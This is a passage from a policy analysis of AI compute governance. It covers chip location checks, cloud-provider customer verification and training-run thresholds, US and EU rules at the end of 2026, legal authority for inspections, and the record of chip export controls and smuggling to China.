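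The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, argues that it could increase chip sales, because the government could allow exports to more countries if it were more confident that chips would stay with their buyers. The Act would require Commerce to report on whether to relax controls for chips with security features. Commerce could also waive the requirements, but only if it found that they were hurting American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other powers hadn't dealt with competition from foreign chips. It would have to send Congress a detailed analysis 30 days before any waiver.

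Both effects are plausible, and nobody has good evidence on which would be larger. For now, most buyers outside China have few alternatives to American designs, so a modest location check is unlikely to drive many of them away. That could change if Chinese chipmakers catch up or if the US government adds remote shutdown.

### Who is using a located chip

Even with perfect location records, a regulator would know very little about what a chip was doing. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates checks on where a chip is from checks on who uses it and what they use it for. Pings and audits check only location. The registry also records the owner or operator, often a cloud company that rents the chip to someone else.

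Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be running regional cloud services for an American company or might be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with links to China. A ping would give the same result in both cases. The article also calls real-time tracking infeasible at scale, which is hard to reconcile with the prototypes and with what Nvidia reportedly told Foster. But it is correct that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it, and better tracking wouldn't change that.

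A company that can't import chips can often rent them through the cloud. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls cloud access a "path of least resistance" for companies trying to get around chip controls. The chips can stay at their registered location while the customer uses them from another country.

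## The next step: checking cloud customers and large training runs

A chip registry lists rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so a developer that rents 10,000 chips and downloads the finished model may not appear in it.

American export controls had the same gap for years. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud wasn't an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A November 2026 rule on overseas data centres narrows the gap for customers from China and other countries under American arms embargoes, but the government won't learn from it who else is training very large models.

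The next step is to give cloud companies duties of their own. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they keep records on their largest customers, check what those customers tell them, and cut off any who break the rules. These duties would cover only customers who rent enough chips to train or run frontier models. Chatbot subscribers would not be covered, because they pay to use a finished model rather than rent chips.

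### What bills and usage data reveal

Heim and colleagues used published privacy policies and interviews with companies in the business to work out what cloud companies already know about their customers:

| Information | Does the cloud company have it? | Could a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours rented | Yes, for billing | Almost impossible |
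| Power use, traffic between servers | Usually, for maintenance | Yes, but the job would run less efficiently |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some companies do | Yes, but the job would run less efficiently |
| Code, training data, model settings | No | Already hidden |

Customers can fake a name much more easily than they can fake chip hours, so the identity check has to be thorough. Banks do "enhanced due diligence" on risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on whoever ultimately owns the client. That would be far too expensive for every cloud customer, but a cloud provider that expects $100 million from one customer can afford to find out who owns it. The provider shouldn't rely on scanned documents, because by early 2024 websites were already claiming to use AI to make convincing photos of fake identity cards.

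The company can start looking for large training runs by checking its customers' orders. Even at full speed, about 3,200 H100s would need a year to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the company can rule out everyone who rents less computing than that without looking at their work.

The remaining customers could declare what they plan to do, and the company could check whether their usage data match. Frontier training keeps thousands of chips almost constantly busy for weeks, with regular patterns of traffic between them and very little to or from the internet. If a customer says it is running weather simulations but its data show this pattern, someone should ask questions, as a bank would about an odd payment.

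Software can do some of this sorting, but the 95% accuracy reported for one classifier probably overstates how well it would work in a commercial data centre. Heim and colleagues note that researchers in such studies mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few hardware setups. They suggest that cloud companies run test jobs on each type of cluster they offer and use the results to train better classifiers. When customers rent whole servers and control all the software on them, the cloud company sees less of what the chips are doing, although it still runs the network that connects them.

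None of this shows what a model can do. A cloud company might be fairly sure that a customer trained a large model, but it wouldn't know whether the training data included virus genomes or whether the developer had run any safety tests. It could find out by reading the customer's files, but its contracts generally forbid that. A technique called confidential computing might eventually allow a sealed area of the chip to confirm one fact, such as which test the developer ran, while keeping everything else secret. The H100 has such an area, but as of 2024 nobody had fully tested this use of it in commercial conditions.

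### How to calculate the size of a training run

Training compute is the result of a multiplication:

chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds = total FLOP

Utilisation is the share of their rated speed that the chips actually achieve. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation for 100 days, or 8,640,000 seconds:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

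That is three and a half times the 10²⁵ at which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and about a third of the 10²⁶ at which the revoked 2023 American order required a report. Clusters of different sizes would reach the two thresholds after these times, at the same speed and utilisation:

| Chips | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years |
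| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |

Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10²⁶ operations takes around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but the formula gives a lower number. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, so 38,000 of them would be enough.

The cloud company knows the number of chips and the hours from its bills, and it can look up the peak speed. Utilisation is harder to determine. If it is somewhere between 30% and 50%, the total in the example is between 2.6 and 4.3 × 10²⁵. For many purposes the company doesn't need to know the utilisation, because it can assume 100% and calculate a ceiling. Here the ceiling is 8.6 × 10²⁵, so the customer can't have reached 10²⁶ on these chips. The customer could have passed 10²⁵, but the company would need measurements to confirm it,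 for example from the counters that H100s already contain.

The ceiling covers everything the customer did with the chips, but legal thresholds apply to individual models. A customer could have used 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on one large model or on ten smaller ones, and would have to show which of these it did.

Training compute can also be estimated from the size of the model and its training data. For the most common designs, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 14 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.4 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer reported an estimate made this way and the cloud company reported one based on chip hours, a regulator could compare the two. A large difference might mean that the developer had left something out, or just that it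 had abandoned a few failed runs.

A law also has to say which operations count. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that switched to 8-bit training could use the same cluster for the same time and report nearly twice as many operations.

The thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ count the total operations used to train a model. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) mistakenly describes them as operations per second, a speed no cluster on Earth could have reached. The 2023 order had a separate speed threshold for reporting a cluster, set at 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. The owner of the 10,000-chip cluster above wouldn't have had to report it, although a month of training on it can pass the European threshold.

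### Reporting customers and cutting them off

Cloud companies could keep most of these records themselves. Heim and colleagues propose that they send information to the government automatically only in specified cases, such as a very large training run. Otherwise, companies would send it in response to a legal demand or when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. A short report listing the customer's name and owners, the number of chips, the dates and the estimated FLOP would be enough to compare with the developer's own report.

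The simplest way to enforce the reporting rule is for the cloud company to withhold a very large cluster until the customer shows that it has notified the regulator. Stopping a job halfway is technically just as easy but much more disruptive. At $2 per chip-hour, 10,000 chips cost $480,000 a day, so a customer whose only offence is late paperwork should probably get a deadline rather than a suspension. A developer that saves copies of its model during training can resume after a suspension, so the main loss is time. Customers also need a quick way to appeal, because cloud companies will sometimes suspend the wrong one.

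For now, a cloud company can close a customer's account, but it can't reliably block one dangerous model and leave the customer's other work running, because it would have to see the customer's code or data. A government that wanted to stop a single model at a hospital or bank might therefore have to ask the hospital or bank to shut it down.

### American and European rules at the end of 2026

The United States has been trying to introduce checks on cloud customers since 19 January 2021, when President Trump signed an order telling the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers (Arnold & Porter, 2024). President Biden's October 2023 order extended this to foreign resellers of American cloud services. It also called for reports on foreign customers who trained large AI models and required American developers to report their own large models.

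In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule to carry out the cloud provisions of both orders. Critics objected mainly that it covered every foreign customer, not just those renting thousands of chips. They thought it would do little to stop hackers and would harm privacy and American cloud sales.

When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he ended the developers' duty to report and removed much of the basis for reports on foreign training runs. Trump's own 2021 order could still have supported the identity checks, but Commerce doesn't appear to have finished the rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still described it as a proposal, based on a March 2025 copy.

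Since then, customer checks have come in through export controls:

- In May 2025 BIS warned that cloud companies might need a licence to train AI models for companies with headquarters in China if they knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Kharon, a company that sells compliance data, summarised the warning.
- In January 2026 BIS made customer checks a condition for certain chip sales to China.
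- In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).
- In November 2026 BIS issued its rule on overseas data centres. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes its demand for "robust due diligence on their customers" by data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters.

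The January rule is narrower than Alexander's description suggests. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies to companies that want to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China or Macau and have BIS review the sale case by case instead of presuming refusal. The buyer must have "rigorous" procedures to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely, and the seller must list any remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS expected only about 100 more licence applications a year. The rule is a useful precedent because it makes a chip buyer responsible for the people who rent from it, but it covers a small part of the market.

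At the end of 2026, no general federal rule requires a cloud company to identify its American customers or report a large training run. If a California developer rented 50,000 chips in Texas to train a model, federal law would not require the cloud company to identify the developer, or either company to report the run.

The EU's AI Act puts its reporting duty on developers, who must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, or of learning that they will. They must also assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents, unless they persuade the Commission that the model doesn't pose systemic risk despite its size. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

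The Commission relies on developers' own figures, as Ansari notes, and has no independent measurements to check them against. The EU does require data centres of 500 kilowatts or more to report their energy use, a threshold that a few hundred H100s would reach. Annual energy totals are far too coarse to reveal a training run, but officials can use them to identify which data centres to ask about.

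### Split jobs, private data centres and ageing thresholds

A developer could train a model partly at one cloud company, save it, and continue at another. Only one company works at a time, so this doesn't need the very fast links required to train at several sites at once. If the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, a developer could split a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ equally between two companies, and each would see only 7.5 × 10²⁵. Criminals similarly split large payments to stay below the amount that banks must report.

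Heim and colleagues think a well-chosen threshold makes splitting difficult. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold is just above today's largest models, a developer would have to spread the next generation over more than ten cloud companies. Few companies have enough chips for even a tenth of such a job. But a developer who wants to go only a little over the limit could still split the work, as in the example.

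Earlier reports would work better. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud companies to count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of the threshold. If companies had to send a confidential notice at a tenth of the threshold, the developer in the example would have to spread the job across 16 cloud companies, instead of two, to avoid being reported. The notice should include the size of the cluster, since 10,000 linked chips are worth asking about even if the customer keeps them for only a week. A government office is probably the best choice to add up the notices, because cloud companies that exchanged information about their customers could get into trouble with antitrust law. The office would also need to know who ultimately owns each customer, or a developer could split the job between shell companies.

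Companies that own their data centres are harder to check, because no outside supplier records and bills their use. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use, so Google's data-centre business, for example, would have to report Google's AI researchers as if they were customers. But a company has little reason to report itself, and cloud companies that have invested in the developers they serve have a weaker form of the same conflict of interest. Proposed remedies include protection for whistleblowers, licences for data-centre operators, and direct inspections.

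A chip registry would help here too, since a regulator could use an owner's chip count to calculate for itself the most computation the owner could have done. But a company with hundreds of thousands of chips could always have exceeded the threshold, so knowing this limit would be of little use. The regulator would still need usage logs and someone to check that they were genuine.

Training thresholds can also miss a lot of what makes a model dangerous. After the main training run, developers improve their models by training them further on smaller sets of examples or rewarding them for solving problems. Someone can do this to an open-weight model for a tiny fraction of the original cost. The usual fix is to count the compute used at every stage. The AI Act's introductory text includes fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data in the total, so a model that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP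 to train would cross the European threshold if its developer used another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to improve it. This doesn't catch distillation very well, because a developer who trains a small model on the answers of a large one can get much of the large model's ability with far less compute.

Inference doesn't add to the training total, however many people use the model. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP for a 400-billion-parameter model. At 10% utilisation, 10,000 chips could produce about 1.25 million tokens a second, enough for about 40,000 copies of the model each writing 30 tokens a second. Someone who stole the model could run all these copies without doing any training. Heim and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for deployment, based on factors such as the number of copies, their access to the internet, and how much they can do without supervision.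 A cloud company could estimate the number of copies from its own data but would have to ask the customer about the rest.

Finally, thresholds go out of date. If the largest training runs keep doubling in size every six months, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run will be a sixteenth of the size of the largest run in two years. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. That tenfold increase would offset only about 20 months of growth at this rate.

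Reviewing the threshold regularly is better than raising it once, because more efficient training is a reason to lower it. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can also designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk based on factors such as its abilities or number of users. It is sensible to use a compute threshold this way, to decide which models officials look at first without treating every model below it as safe.

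### Legal authority for reports and inspections

American agencies have only part of the authority that these measures would need. It comes from three laws:

| Law | What the government can do | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Control dealings with foreign persons during a declared national emergency | American customers |
| Defense Production Act | Demand information from companies to assess American industry | Continuing checks on whether the information is true |
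| Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Require licences, with conditions, for exports of listed goods and their later transfer abroad | Computing that Americans rent at home |

The 2023 order used emergency powers for the rules on foreign cloud customers, so those rules could last only as long as presidents kept renewing the emergency. It used the Defense Production Act for American developers and owners of large clusters, but Heim and colleagues doubt that this law could support a permanent system of reports and verification.

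Export law lets BIS act quickly, and the agency issued both of its 2026 rules without first asking for public comment. But courts might not accept that renting out a chip counts as exporting it, particularly since BIS said for years that it didn't. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. The November rule avoids some of this risk by requiring a licence for the chips that go into a data centre rather than for the rental.

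Congress would have to pass a new law to cover domestic training runs properly. The law would need to say who must report and at what threshold, let an agency check the reports, and give cloud companies clear authority to suspend a customer. Without that authority, a company that stopped a $100 million job at an official's informal request could be sued for breach of contract.

The Constitution limits what such a law could allow. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. A cloud company's customer list is similar to a guest register. Congress could probably require the company to keep one, and an agency could demand to see it, but the company would need a chance to object.

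Inspectors who want to enter a data centre would normally need the owner's consent or a warrant. An inspection warrant is easier to get than a criminal one, since the agency can justify it with a neutral inspection plan and doesn't need evidence of a crime. The Supreme Court has allowed inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and gun dealing, but in *Patel* it counted only four and refused to add hotels. Congress could license data centres and hope that courts would eventually treat them the same way, but a law that provided for warrants would be safer. Inspectors could still make surprise visits, because a judge can approve a warrant without telling the owner.

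The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that offer computing services to the public from volunteering customer records to the government, with exceptions for emergencies and a few other cases. The government can get a customer's name, payment details and the type of service used with a subpoena, but it generally needs a warrant for stored content. These limits suit the staged approach fairly well, since basic customer records are the easiest to obtain. They may also explain why supporters of the Cloud Security Act say cloud companies need "legal clarity" before they can report suspicious customers.

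It is less clear whether the government could force a company to build new monitoring tools. Bernabei and colleagues recall that in 2016 the FBI wanted Apple to help unlock the iPhone of a suspected terrorist in San Bernardino. Apple fought the demand, and the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before the court could decide. A law that relied on existing billing records would be much less likely to cause such a fight than one that required new software on every chip.

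Reports on foreign customers can also conflict with foreign law. Europe's data protection rules cover information about people, such as directors' passports, but mostly not information about companies, such as their total chip-hours. The EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they didn't protect Europeans well enough. Foreign customers also have practical reasons to worry, since Microsoft disclosed that American intelligence orders in 2022 covered more than 42,000 accounts.

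Heim and colleagues suggest that an American cloud company could report a customer in an allied country to that country's government, which would pass on some of the information to Washington. This would probably be slower, and it would work only if the ally had its own reporting system. The EU could adapt its existing system, but would have to extend the reporting duty from developers to cloud companies.

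## What chip export controls show about enforcement

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep its best AI chips out of China. This is the longest and largest effort by any government to enforce a rule through the AI chip supply chain, so it is the best available evidence on whether the staged approach would work.

Chip export controls are an imperfect test of staged control. BIS has had to keep restricted chips from rich buyers in a country where reselling them is legal, which is much harder than getting Amazon to file a report. But BIS also skipped the first stage. It began by refusing sales, and it had no registry to show where earlier chips had gone.

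### Four years of changing rules

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required to send the most powerful AI chips, and machines for making advanced chips, to China |
| October 2023 | A wider definition of restricted chips |
| December 2024 | New limits on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines |
| January 2025 | The "diffusion framework", with limits on chip imports for most of the world |
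| April 2025 | Licences required for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China |
| May 2025 | Diffusion framework withdrawn |
| July 2025 | H20 restriction lifted |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case approval for selling chips such as the H200 to China |
| November 2026 | Limits on sales to third-party data centres abroad, and licences for five more countries |

The first US export controls on AI chips, which ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* calls unprecedented, covered only chips that were fast at both calculating and communicating, so Nvidia designed versions for China with slower links. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted those too, in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20, which it could legally sell to China until the US restricted it in April 2025. By then China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents,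 according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

BIS designed the diffusion framework around the difficulty of enforcement. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes its three tiers of countries. Eighteen allies could buy freely, and countries under American arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could buy almost nothing. Each remaining country could import the equivalent of 49,901 H100s through 2027, and more if the buyers passed a security review. CSIS reads the framework as an admission that the US couldn't police every buyer, so the US tried to reduce the number of spare chips available to smugglers.

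Orders of up to 1,699 H100-equivalents needed only a notice to BIS and didn't count towards the national cap, so thirty small buyers could together have imported more than the cap allowed. The caps were also very tight for some countries. At 1.25 kilowatts per H100, the chips allowed under a full cap would have used about 62 megawatts, and Malaysia was on course for around 3,500 megawatts of data centres by 2027. American cloud companies could have built some of that under separate permissions. The Trump administration withdrew the framework days before most of it was due to take effect, so nobody knows whether the caps would have reduced smuggling.

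The January 2026 rule instead reopened H200 sales to China, on conditions that the Institute for Security and Technology describes. Sellers must certify that the exports won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. Shipments to China can't exceed half of the equivalent shipments to US users. Each chip must also pass through a testing laboratory in the United States on its way to China, which lets the government collect a 25% tariff.

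Those conditions are fairly easy to enforce, because they apply before the chips reach China. The conditions on buyers, who must screen remote users and may not resell freely, are much harder to enforce. The institute doubts that anyone can audit them properly, since a buyer can redirect chips after import and American officials have little power inside China.

BIS issued the latest rule on 16 November 2026. It restricts sales of AI chips to third-party data centres abroad, to stop companies headquartered in China and other embargoed countries from renting the chips there. The Commerce Secretary found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so sales of advanced AI chips to those countries now need licences too. Johnson reports that companies with pending sales have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

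The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that a Chinese company may legally build one there and use it from abroad. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to cloud computing, but the bill isn't law yet.

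### How many chips got through

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. This is close to Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips, with a 90% range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. Many of the chips were newer and faster than the H100, so the median estimate of their total computing power is higher, at about 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

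Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or were sent to China, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling.

The second adjustment changes the estimate far more. Suppose 150,000 H100-equivalents remain after the reduction. If investigators have found a quarter of all smuggling, which is roughly Epoch AI's central assumption, the true total is 600,000. It would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10% and under 190,000 at 80%. These last two figures are close to the ends of Epoch AI's range for this method. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so Epoch AI based its assumption partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

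Epoch AI's other method starts from the black market in China. It multiplies the number of sellers, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first method.

Other estimates are somewhat lower:

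| Estimate | Period | Median, chips | Median, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 | Not given |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | 2024–25 | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 | 663,000 |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its black-market model from CNAS.

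Nanos and colleagues used trade statistics instead. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China, mainly because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first ships them. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. Many of these servers are ordinary ones that anyone may export. But the average price of those arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia was $350,000 to $450,000 in 2026, and Nanos and colleagues say only AI servers cost that much. They count at least $11 billion of suspicious trade that year.

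SemiAnalysis also says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.25 kilowatts each, that would be 1.2 million H100s. This is above Epoch AI's median but covers most of an additional year, so both estimates could be right. SemiAnalysis sells the detailed data behind its figure to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check it.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that compute smuggled into China made up about 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Because the world's stock had grown roughly elevenfold in two years, the smuggled compute also equals 3–4% of what manufacturers produced in 2024 and 2025. It is a much larger share of China's supply. Judging by Epoch AI's ratios, China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and its own production.

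| Smuggled compute, H100-equivalents | Compared with China's legal and domestic supply | Share of all China's AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low) | 24% | 19% |
| 660,000 (median) | 55% | 35% |
| 1.6 million (high) | 133% | 57% |

The country targeted by the export controls may have had 50% more compute than it was supposed to have, even though 96% of all new chips were accounted for, which a regulator would probably call a success. Any rule that aims to keep chips from a small group of buyers faces the same problem, because the total supply is much larger than what those buyers need.

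### Which checks failed

The two largest cases in Epoch AI's list, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the list's total computing power. Large schemes are easier to find, so the real proportion is probably lower. But if it is close to 90%, BIS could have prevented a great deal of smuggling by looking closely at a few very big customers.

The Justice Department has charged people at Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion through another company. These are allegations, and prosecutors specifically trace only $510 million worth of the servers to China. They also say the intermediary couldn't have stored or used the servers it was buying. Epoch AI estimates that the case involves about 80,000 chips, which would need more than 100 megawatts to run. Anyone who asked for the data centre's address and power contract should have become suspicious.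 But a salesperson who stands to earn a commission may not ask, and in this case the accused worked for the seller.

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia looked for them and found equipment containing about 86,000. The other 50,000 may not all be in China, since some could have been in transit or in storage. Still, if auditors had picked ten chips at random from Megaspeed's purchase records, they would have had about a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. American rules didn't require anyone to regularly compare purchase records with the chips that could be located.

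The US government was also slow to act on Megaspeed. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted BIS. Commerce then delayed blacklisting the company for months. It finally blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November, after a scandal over personal ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive. Huang resigned that month but soon returned.

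In a smaller case that has got further in court, Hao Global illegally exported 1,776 H100s that are believed to have reached China, according to a plea deal that Epoch AI cites. The shipping papers were false, which shows the weakness of relying on an exporter's own description of the goods. With a chip registry, a customs officer could look up a serial number and compare the record with that description.

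Public records could also have helped enforcement. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the security research group C4ADS, used Chinese government records, trade data and company filings to trace how restricted chips probably reach China. The routes included purchases by Chinese universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

Ownership checks have gaps even when everyone obeys the law. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that both companies had Chinese owners. A check based on the delivery address would pass them as American customers.

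### What enforcement costs after a resale

BIS had a budget of $191 million a year in 2024 and 2025 and roughly 500 to 600 staff, who handle every kind of controlled export. The White House asked for $313 million for 2026, and IAPS urged Congress to approve the request. Congress provided about $235 million.

The 466,000 smuggled chips in Epoch AI's estimate would have cost about $14 billion at the price per chip in the Supermicro case, about $31,000. BIS spent less than $400 million over the same two years. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, which calls for a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to Chinese entities, says documented smuggling profits far exceed the agency's budget. Black-market prices make that claim plausible. Epoch AI reports that they can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a scheme that moved $2.5 billion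 of servers could add at least $1.25 billion to their price.

Only a penalty above $200 million would deter a smuggler who buys $100 million of servers, resells them for $150 million and has a 25% chance of getting caught. Few resellers could pay that much, so prison is the main deterrent, but many resellers live where American police can't arrest them.

BIS carries out more than a thousand inspections abroad in a typical year, covering goods from machine tools to aircraft parts. In 2025 it had about a dozen officers posted abroad to do them, and one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. An officer who visited four sites a week would manage about 200 a year. That might be enough to inspect every large data centre in Malaysia, but not to follow chips through a series of distributors in several countries.

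American officials also depend on other governments. American Action Forum notes that American controls have historically been stricter than those in Europe and Asia, and that companies evade them through subsidiaries and intermediaries. BIS finds cases through inspections, intelligence, trade and licensing data, industry tips, and companies' disclosures of their own violations. By the time it has a lead, the chips may have changed hands several times.

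So the argument that a few suppliers are cheap to regulate applies to Nvidia and its direct customers, but not to the people who buy from those customers. More inspectors would help, but the money would probably be better spent making sellers prove regularly that large customers still have the chips they bought. The sellers would do most of the counting, and BIS could check a random sample. Location verification could make those checks even cheaper.

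### Effects on Chinese AI

Black-market prices show that export controls burden Chinese buyers even when some chips get through. A developer who pays 1.5 to 2 times the normal price can buy only half to two-thirds as many chips on a fixed budget. The chips may also come without a warranty or the manufacturer's support.

Chinese developers clearly have less compute than American ones, though export controls are only part of the reason. Brookings attributes the gap to a lack of capital as well as the controls. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. A developer with so much less money would have fewer chips even without export controls.

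Brookings puts the delay to Chinese models from export controls at several months or more. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, mentions a delay of up to nine months and attributes it partly to a crackdown on distillation.

A rough calculation suggests that the delay should be longer. Rhodium Group's scenarios imply that the US will have about six times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2027. If the compute used for leading models doubles every six months, a sixfold shortage corresponds to a delay of about 15 months. Chinese developers may be making up the difference by using their chips more efficiently, copying American methods, or putting a larger share of their compute into a few models. By the same arithmetic, if China lost the third of its compute that smugglers may have supplied, it would fall another three or four months behind.

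That gives an idea of what perfect enforcement would achieve. How much three or four months matters depends on how fast AI is advancing and how a government would use the time.

The controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. The Cipher Brief argues that they bought time but encouraged a separate Chinese industry that the US can't influence. The Asia Society replies that China had been spending heavily to become self-sufficient in semiconductors since 2014, and that the controls forced its companies to use worse alternatives at a critical time. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC's costs are estimated to be 40–50% above TSMC's on comparable five-nanometre chips, and the share of its chips that work is only about a third of TSMC's.

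China's response to the January rule supports the Asia Society's side. If controls were the main reason for buying Chinese chips, companies should have returned to Nvidia once they could, but Beijing didn't let them do so freely. The Institute for Security and Technology describes reports that Beijing made some buyers of foreign chips also buy a minimum number of domestic ones. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large imports. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so by Epoch AI's median estimate, that stockpile had almost as much computing power as smugglers had brought into China in two years.

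Even so, the controls may have affected China's plans. A government that has seen the US cut off its chips once may keep preparing for another cutoff, no matter what the US sells it in the meantime. If so, the controls have already done any damage they were going to do, and relaxing them wouldn't undo it.

### Tighter controls or more sales

Rhodium Group describes two camps. Anthropic and many China hawks want tighter controls because AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human help, which could give the leading country a decisive advantage. They also argue that the US can slow its own AI development safely only if China slows down too. Huang and others in the technology industry expect AI to improve more gradually. They think tighter controls would make China self-reliant sooner, and that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American ones.

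Nvidia would earn billions from sales to China and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so both have a lot of money at stake. But each has supporters with less direct interests. CFR favours keeping the controls because it doesn't expect Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to make up for the lost imports. CNAS (2026) adds that, while chips are scarce, each one sold to China is one fewer for American companies and democratic allies. That argument would no longer hold if supply caught up with demand.

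Rhodium Group estimated how many times more compute the US would have than Chinese firms under two policies. Under one, sales would be higher and Chinese companies would rent American compute through large American cloud companies. Under the other, the US would enforce its limits on smuggling and remote access and stop licensing H200s.

| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking stays weak | 2030, if it grows strongly |
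|---|---|---|---|
| More sales and rentals | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The selling camp's main argument is that tighter controls would make Chinese chipmaking grow strongly, while sales would keep it weak. If that is right, the table shows that the US would have five times as much compute as China in 2030 under either policy. Tighter enforcement would give the US a much bigger lead in 2027 than sales would. Sales would bring in more money and give the US leverage over China for as long as China needed American chips.

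The case for selling chips to China depends on sales leading it to build much less of its own chip industry, and the evidence from 2026 suggests they won't. Tighter enforcement is projected to lead to a larger gap in 2030 whether Chinese chipmaking succeeds or fails, though a larger gap isn't automatically better for someone who worries about an arms race.

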